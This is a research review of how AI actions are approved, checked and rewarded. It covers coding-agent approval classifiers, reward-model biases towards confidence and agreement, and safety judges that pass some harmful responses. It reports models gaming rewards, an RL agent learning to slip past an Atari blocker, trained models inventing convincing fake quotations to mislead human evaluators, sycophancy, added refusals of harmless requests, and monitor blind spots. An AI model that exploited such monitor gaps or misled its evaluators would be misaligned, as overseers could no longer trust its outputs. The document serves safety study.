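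Auto mode's classifier also misses fewer attacks when it has more information about the agent's surroundings. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work to test what it missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier additional facts, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%.

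### Harm in real sessions

The tester study measured whether people block a command, but nothing could go wrong if they didn't. Anthropic also looked at real work from May and June 2026, using sessions that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

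Unlike a single click, the two scales separate harm from permission. At a severity of 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, however, and the safety system may have flagged sessions differently in the two modes. If 63 sessions in each mode did serious harm, but the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. People also choose their mode, so those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show how much harm switching modes would prevent.

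### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run local commands, and it needs approval to do anything outside. Since April 2026, a second agent, Auto-review, can handle these approval requests in place of the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it receives tool outputs, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier, and can look up missing facts without changing anything.

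Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone.

Trębacz and colleagues test their reviewer, Auto-review, against two standards. For usability, they compare its decisions with requests that users had approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. This measure treats every user approval as correct, so blocking a dangerous command that a tired user had approved would count as needless friction. For safety, they use synthetic dangerous cases, because ordinary traffic contains too few real ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the cases in which an overeager agent tried to transfer data, weaken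 security or do something irreversible. It does not control what happens inside the sandbox, and the researchers warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

### When the machine asks a person

Automated approvers still hand some decisions back to people. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But sending every action to a person isn't necessarily safer. In Turan's simulation of a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions get through when the reviewer checks every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer checks only 64% of actions. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people.

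Yan's experiment shows that people can also approve actions that go beyond the task when a system correctly flags them. In one group, a model decided which of the assistant's 18 actions needed a person's approval. It sent participants ten, including all seven that went beyond the task, and they approved those seven 46.1% of the time. Another group wrote their own rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could have banned whole categories, but chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant did ask about actions that went beyond the task, they approved two-thirds of them.

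## Do reward models measure quality or what raters like?

A reward model predicts which of two answers a rater would choose, so its score depends on everything that sways the choice. Raters tend to choose the more accurate answer when they can tell which one it is. They also tend to choose answers that sound confident or agree with the user. Training on this score can therefore improve a language model's answers or only make them more appealing.

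Raters work under better conditions than a developer who clicks through permission prompts. They can compare two answers side by side, and they are often paid to judge them. They still miss many errors, some kinds far more often than others.

### Confidence and agreement

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how much a single quality score captures. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, such as summaries and how-to guides, for ten kinds of error. Language models had written most of the texts. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the texts contained any, so the experiment couldn't show how much raters care about it.

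The researchers then gave the language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. They told crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked a subset of the texts themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Instructed tone | Texts in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Texts in which the researchers found factual errors |
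|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in exactly the wrong order. Authoritative texts contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, yet crowdworkers flagged them less than a third as often. A predictor trained on these labels would learn to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. As with the cleanup script, a developer couldn't correct this by moving a threshold, because the miss rate depends on the tone. The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 texts per tone and knew what they were testing for.

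Assertive texts also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may simply sound more confident.

Raters also favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a mistake. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. Then they fitted a formula to the raters' choices:

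P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i).

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does, while α_i measures how much that feature helps an answer get chosen. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

Answers were more likely to win if they were truthful, and also if they matched the user's beliefs and preferences. Matching the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

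*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, suggests that raters' preference for agreement is less of a fault than it sounds, because a model should agree with a user who is right. A language model judged whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them, and its judgments matched people's about 92% of the time. In three large datasets of human choices, the two answers raters compared often agreed with the user to the same degree. When they differed, raters chose the one that agreed more about 59% of the time in two datasets and 52% in the third.

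Raters' preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had made a correct factual claim. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the datasets disagreed. In data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's dataset the margin was 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, which samples raters across five countries to study their differing values, it was −2.3 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. One plausible reason for the difference is that Chatbot Arena's voters often made the claims themselves.

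Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human feedback doesn't generally teach models to flatter. But they add that if most users in a dataset are right, raters will mostly choose agreement for good reasons, and a reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general.

Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an automated judge turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model on its grades. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasized these values than when they played them down. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

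### People can prefer advice that misleads them

In *RLHS*, shoppers lowered their ratings of a chatbot once they learned how their purchases had turned out. People who get personal advice may never learn how it turned out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these writers were, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

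To find out how such answers affect people, the researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts like those on the forum, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either affirming or critical. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do.

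| Effect of affirming replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

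Yet participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were more willing to ask it for advice again. Telling them that an AI had written the reply lowered their ratings but didn't protect them from its influence. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to give higher scores to the replies that left people less willing to put things right.

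The evidence that participants were worse off is clearest for the imagined conflicts, where other people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not follow what happened to the relationships. They also had no neutral reply for comparison, so part of the difference may come from criticism putting people off or making them more contrite.

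Asking raters to watch for flattery may not help much, because they don't always recognize it. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites another experiment in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them less biased.

### How training amplifies a weak preference

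A small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on a model trained to maximize the resulting score. If β is the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result of the training is a model that gives answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving that answer and r(y) is its score.

Suppose an agreeable answer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeableness then adds log(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points, to an answer's reward. With β = 0.1 (a value chosen for illustration), training multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^2.4, or about 11. If half of the model's answers were agreeable before training, 92% would be afterward.

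Reward models also give points for truthfulness, so training can make a model both more truthful and more agreeable. The two conflict when the user is wrong. If the reward model detects the error, it may give more points for a correct answer than for agreement, but if it misses the error, it rewards only agreement.

Sharma and colleagues tested such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions. They wrote bare corrections and used a language model to write corrections with explanations and persuasive answers that agreed with the misconception. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive agreement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with explanations above agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder,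 so more labels from similar raters might not have fixed the reward model.

Selecting answers with this reward model still made them more truthful, though much less than a better judge would have. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each question, and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with the roughly 25% that would have been if a judge that always scored truthful answers higher had selected them. Some forms of sycophancy increased when Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage.

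### When a higher score stops helping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers keep optimizing a language model to raise its score from a reward model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimization.

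The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's answers have moved from where they started. If the developer draws several answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gain in the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − βd).

With reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In these formulas, α is how quickly the score improves at first, and β (a different quantity from the penalty above) is how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the distance a developer can go before the score starts to fall and the gain at the peak. Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size that Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for each size.

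The gold model stood in for the raters, so this result shows a gap between predicted and actual approval. When the gold score fell, the simulated raters liked the language model's answers less. A better reward model reduces that problem. But if raters mistake confidence for accuracy, the gold score includes the same mistake and can keep rising while the answers get less accurate.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that over-optimization, with the same rise and fall, also appears when developers train a language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues had also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxies, but did not find a formula for its effect on the outcome. Eisenstein and colleagues showed in experiments that combining several reward models helps against over-optimization but doesn't remove the errors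 the models share.

Developers can also over-optimize for real users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

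The users' ratings couldn't have revealed the problem, because the model had learned to earn that kind of approval. The testers applied a different standard. OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy and treat concerns about a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when its metrics looked good.

### Training a model to convince its evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make people worse at judging a model. They used two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare what people approved with what was right.

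In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. The researchers trained the evaluators beforehand, dropped those who did poorly, and paid more for correct verdicts.

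The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models of seven billion parameters, one for question answering and one for programming. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

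People then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

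Approval rose, but the answers became barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. On the questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On the programs, their average time rose from 540 to 558 seconds, and they wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

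Their comments help explain the change. Before training, the model often argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards it argued consistently and invented more convincing quotations and statistics. Its wrong programs passed the tests people tended to write and were harder to read, so evaluators relied on those tests instead of following the logic. In one example, a wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

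Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers. In question answering, they more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. In programming, the increase was mainly in wrong answers they were 75% sure were right, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard. These figures aren't true probabilities, because the pay rewarded people for taking a side, but they still show that confidence rose.

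If a developer trained the next reward model on these verdicts, the model would learn from evaluators whom the first round had made confidently wrong. Taking a majority vote among more evaluators might then make the errors more common. If five evaluators each independently accept 41.0% of wrong answers, a majority accepts about 33%, but if each accepts 65.1%, a majority accepts about 77%. Wen and colleagues ran only one round, so this is a projection, and real evaluators wouldn't err independently.

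The set-up probably made misleading answers more likely than in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues list the question and the answer options as the model's training input, but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model couldn't look up the answer, and inventing evidence was one of the few ways left to get a higher reward. The reward models apparently lacked the passage too, so they couldn't have recognized a false quotation. In programming, the reward reproduced a known weakness of the evaluators. Wen and colleagues defend this choice by noting that the reward matched people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) about as well as two people's verdicts matched each other (0.63).

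The models were also far weaker than current ones, and only ten evaluators worked on the programming task. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people with different abilities might do better or worse. More time could also help, since three minutes is very little time to check an argument against a passage of that length.

But a control experiment supports their explanation. When they trained the models on correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than in the main experiments. The effect therefore depended largely on using a reward that a convincing wrong answer could earn, not on reinforcement learning alone.

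The researchers also tried to catch wrong programs with a probe of the model's activations. In earlier work, a similar probe detected bad code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. The new probe did little better than chance on this model's programs. Success at detecting deliberately trained misbehaviour may therefore be weak evidence that a probe can detect errors that arise from ordinary training.

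### Why some reward errors do no harm

Errors in a reward model don't all matter equally, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify errors by their effect on training. In a simplified version of their model, each possible answer y has a strength that determines how likely the language model is to give it. Training changes this strength at the rate

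π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the average reward of the model's answers. Answers with above-average rewards become stronger, and common answers change faster than rare ones.

An error is usually harmless if the answer's reward stays below average. If the average is 0 and a bad answer gets −0.3 instead of −0.8, training still makes it less likely. Errors on very rare answers also matter little, at least for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that the effect stays small up to a given time if the answers are rare enough to begin with. The longer the training, the rarer the answers have to be, so an error with little effect in a short run could matter if training continues.

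More surprisingly, some errors in the rewards can help training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and all others are worth −1. The average reward is then −0.62. With correct rewards, the mediocre answer gains strength at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the best one at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, about 18 times slower. The model can end up giving the mediocre answer almost every time, which leaves it little to learn from, and progress nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

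If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the best answer is above average, and training moves directly toward it. Raters who are too harsh on passable answers could therefore speed up learning. But if the reward model wrongly gives a common bad answer a mediocre reward, the same mechanism can slow training, even though the model still ranks the best answer first.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both could teach it both. Half rewards did not cause this problem when the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start.

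A reward model's accuracy is a weak guide to how well training will go. Developers usually measure ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above the alternatives. This measure counts every wrong ranking equally. One reward model might misrank 20% of pairs, all between poor answers that training would discourage anyway. Another might misrank only 5%, but each time give the top score to a confident falsehood that the language model often produces. Training with the second model would probably do far more damage, even though its accuracy is higher.

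To test this, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They compared ranking accuracy with the improvement in a "true" reward, using another reward model as the "true" one. They also tried a version of ranking accuracy that ignores wrong rankings when all the less preferred answers score below the language model's average. This version usually predicted the improvement better, but its correlation stayed below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative. Reward models' results on a standard benchmark predicted the improvement even less well than their results on the prompts used in training.

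The "true" reward also came from a model of people's preferences, so these correlations measure how well accuracy predicts approval after training, not how well it predicts whether the answers are correct or safe.

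## What happens when a safety classifier's verdicts decide what is checked or rewarded?

A safety classifier's verdict may determine whether anyone looks at an action, or how much reward a model earns for it. An early experiment with Atari games used a classifier in both roles.

### A blocker trained on human interventions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted agents to learn a game without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the game in slow motion and blocked every catastrophic move before it happened. The agent made a safe move instead and received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker, an approval predictor, oversaw the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. To avoid missing catastrophes,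 the researchers could start with a threshold that blocked far too many moves and relax it only until the agent could learn.

This worked in two of three games. The researchers defined a catastrophe in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders as shooting one's own barriers. Agents without oversight did these things more than ten thousand times, while agents under the Blocker never did. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that had been rewarded in earlier training for entering the forbidden zone.

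In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Agents tend to discover that dying at the right moment lets them replay part of that level, where points are easier to get. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker missed these deaths, presumably because this position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The agent explored partly at random, and the deaths that the Blocker missed earned more points, so it learned to get around the Blocker without anyone training it to.

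Saunders and colleagues then looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. Retraining cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. The repair was quick because the game recorded every death, whatever the Blocker's verdict, and because the researchers could recognize a wrong label on a second look.

The scheme also takes more human time as agents get safer. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes to learn from, so the person had to work for about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, they occurred in only about one observation in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

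### Trusting confident verdicts and checking the rest

Newer designs send only uncertain cases to a stronger, more expensive judge. A judge that costs less to run first gives each case a probability, and its confident verdicts stand.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, added a statistical guarantee to this design. For example, to have the judge agree with people at least 90% of the time, a team collects a few hundred human-labeled cases, starts with a very high confidence threshold, and lowers it as long as the data show with high statistical confidence that disagreement above the threshold stays below 10%. In one test on chatbot answers, a chain of three judges agreed with people over 80% of the time on the 79.1% of cases it settled, and the two cheaper judges settled most of those. The guarantee is about agreement with the majority of annotators, so it covers approval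 and not harm. It is also an average, so the judge can still disagree with people often on some kinds of cases.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested the design with Jev, the decision model whose most confident errors other judges mostly repeated. OpenAI's GPT-6 costs 277 times as much per judgment as Jev. On 1,610 pairs of answers, Jev passed the 31% on which its confidence was low to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the cost. Jev nearly matched GPT-6 when the text alone was enough to reach a verdict, but trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic. The design works because Jev is usually less confident in those areas, though low confidence was a less reliable sign of error when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one.

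AI companies use similar designs to catch dangerous requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of Google's model and needs very little computation. The system accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

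In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a stronger check, which combines the probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic found that the two catch partly different attacks, so combining them helps with flagged exchanges. But an attack the probe passes never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have caught it.

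Developers can also use a gate during training. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a reward model compare most pairs of answers and sent a strong judge only the pairs least like the reward model's training data. This worked better than sending the same number of pairs chosen at random. But like an ensemble, this gate wouldn't send the judge a familiar kind of answer that raters had consistently misjudged.

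### Harm that the gate lets through

In all these designs, nobody rechecks what the first judge confidently passes. Lee and colleagues studied these cases. They asked Jev whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm, and took the probability of "yes" as p. Jev's confidence is c = max(p, 1 − p). They set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts were correct on 100 calibration cases. Jev therefore passes a response when p is about 0.07 or lower, flags it when p is 0.93 or higher, and escalates everything in between. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev passes.

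They tested this gate on 1,609 human-labeled responses, 267 of them harmful. For comparison, they set two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, to each escalate 19.4% of responses, the same share as Jev.

| Judge | Confident misses | Of these, missed by Jev too | Harmless responses confidently flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 30 (11.2%) | – | 0 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 29 (10.9%) | 15 | 4 |
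| WildGuard | 33 (12.4%) | 16 | 1 |

Llama-Guard-3 missed more of Jev's 30 misses than the 3 or so expected if the judges' errors were independent, so replacing one classifier with the other would leave many of the same errors. Waiting for an update would also leave many of them, since a newer version of Jev had 29 confident misses on the same responses.

The 95% rule doesn't reveal this problem. Jev's confident verdicts on these responses were about 97.7% correct, above the target, because most of the responses were harmless. But every error was a harmful response judged harmless, and one in nine harmful responses passed without further checking.

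Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, or about five, but escalated 63% of all responses. That added about 700 checks, 25 of them on harmful responses. Turan's 50-to-1 example treats missing a harmful response as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If checking a safe response is as bad as a false alarm, the higher threshold would be worthwhile only if the stronger judge caught at least 14 of the 25.

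A stronger verifier can miss fewer errors but still reject correct answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system in which a verifier checks a cheaper model's mathematics without seeing the answer key, and a stronger model replaces any answer the verifier rejects. On hard problems, a cheap verifier accepted 42% of the wrong answers. Two stronger ones accepted only 5% to 9%, but one of them rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. The cheap verifier also missed a larger share of errors as the answering model improved. On easier problems, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were subtler. A verifier may therefore become less reliable when the developer upgrades the model it checks.

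Rajput and colleagues also tried to improve the answering model by training it on corrected versions of the rejected answers, but this damaged the model. Its true error rate varied between 14% and 32%, while the error rate estimated through the verifier stayed near 3%. This was a single run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

### Training a model on the judge's score

Because Jev has a known blind spot, a language model trained with its rewards might learn to produce the kind of harm it misses, by analogy with the Road Runner agent. To test this, Lee and colleagues used rewards from Jev to train two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On harmful requests, a response earned 1 − p. On ordinary and borderline requests, a response earned less the more likely it was to be a refusal, so refusing everything was a bad strategy. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, measured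 the harm without affecting the rewards.

The results depend on whether one looks at the amount of confidently passed harm or at its share of all remaining harm. In the main run, with Qwen3Guard as the measure, 10,000 responses to harmful requests would have included:

| | First 50 steps | Steps 150 to 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 |
| Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed | 148 | 54 |
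| Share confidently passed | 14% | 18% |

The amount fell from 1.48% of responses to 0.54%, while the share rose. Training reduced both the harm that Jev detects and the harm it misses, but the detected harm fell faster, so Jev missed a larger share of what remained. Someone who looked only at the share might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to evade Jev.

The amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven of them. The share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons, one for each run under each of four definitions of harm. These definitions overlap, so the results are weaker evidence than 44 independent comparisons would be.

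Using the probability alone made Llama's answers to ordinary requests worse. They beat the original model's in only 23% and 34% of comparisons in the two main runs. Adding a reward for helpfulness raised these win rates to 59% and 53%, and the success rate of attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to 1.7% and 3.3%.

Lee and colleagues then kept Jev as the judge but turned its probability p into a yes-or-no reward of 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In two Llama runs, confidently passed harm rose from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. Overall harm fell slightly in the first run, from 17.1% to 16.5%, and more in the second, from 19.5% to 12.4%. The success rate on HarmBench fell to about 16% in both, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have approved this reward.

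The rise is less certain than it looks from these totals. It was significant only on medical and mental-health requests, where it was 5.2 and 6.7 points, and only when measured with Qwen3Guard. There was no significant change on those requests when measured with the other model. Lee and colleagues also didn't try the yes-or-no reward on Qwen.

### Why the form of the reward might matter

As in the experiments with verifiers, training reinforces the responses that score above their group's average. Suppose a group of eight has six refusals, which Jev scores at p = 0.01, and two responses with harmful details, which it scores at 0.05 and 0.40. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight get 1 point, so the model learns nothing from them. With the probability-based reward, the refusals get 0.99 and the other two get 0.95 and 0.60, so training favours the refusals over both, even though Jev confidently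 passes the response at 0.05. Training can therefore favour refusals over harmful responses that the judge confidently misses, as long as the judge scores those responses slightly worse.

Now suppose one of the refusals is replaced by a blatantly harmful response with p = 0.90. With the yes-or-no reward, the other seven responses are above average, so training reinforces the two subtly harmful ones as strongly as the refusals. With a reward based on the probability, the response at 0.40 falls below average and becomes less likely. This could explain why the yes-or-no reward increased the harmful responses that the classifier passed, rather than just failing to reduce them, though nobody has tested this explanation.

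In the Llama experiments, 92% of the groups for harmful requests had eight identical rewards when the reward was yes-or-no, compared with 70% to 75% when it was a probability. Lee and colleagues also point out that where rewards did differ, the yes-or-no rewards were much further apart (a standard deviation of 0.41 against 0.06). But their training method divides rewards by the group's spread, which should cancel most of that difference, so the comparisons lost to identical rewards are probably more important.

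Other runs suggest that the form of the verdicts is not the only factor. When GPT-4o mini supplied yes-or-no verdicts, passed harm rose on Llama and fell on Qwen, but none of these changes was significant. When WildGuard's probability replaced Jev's, passed harm as measured by gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of two runs. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe and showed almost no change in passed harm, so a developer who used it as the only outside measure would have missed the problem.

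Using a probability didn't prevent exploitation in mathematics either. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school problems, rewarding them according to the probability a judge gave that their answer was correct. In one pairing of model and judge, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%, while the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%. The number of accepted wrong answers also rose. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones generally accepted a smaller share of wrong answers. With the best judge, the same model ended with 47% of its wrong answers accepted.

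The results may differ from the Jev runs because the models had different ways to earn the reward. A chat model can always refuse a harmful request, which is harmless and well rewarded, but a small model that can't solve a problem has no equally easy honest option. In Wang's experiment, even rewarding truly correct answers did not measurably improve the smallest model.

Lee and colleagues added a second judge during training by sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to GPT-4o mini. This did not make the Llama models clearly safer, and they refused more borderline requests that were in fact harmless. On one test set, refusals rose from 26% to 50% for one model and from 16% to 39% for the other.

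### Are the confident misses really errors?

All these training results used other models' labels to determine what was harmful, so Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Jev had confidently passed 60 of these responses that Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of the 60 (13.3%, confidence interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Qwen3Guard had called 18 of them outright unsafe, which is the definition of harm used in the training results, and the final human label was "harmful" for two of those (11.1%). The automatic measure therefore seems to overstate how much harmful content Jev confidently passed by a factor of seven to nine.

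The finding that the amount fell could still hold, because the trend would be the same if Qwen3Guard exaggerated equally at the start and end of training. But the audit covered only the end, so it can't confirm this. It also left out the yes-or-no runs, so nobody has checked whether people would see harm in the extra health answers that made the yes-or-no reward look dangerous.

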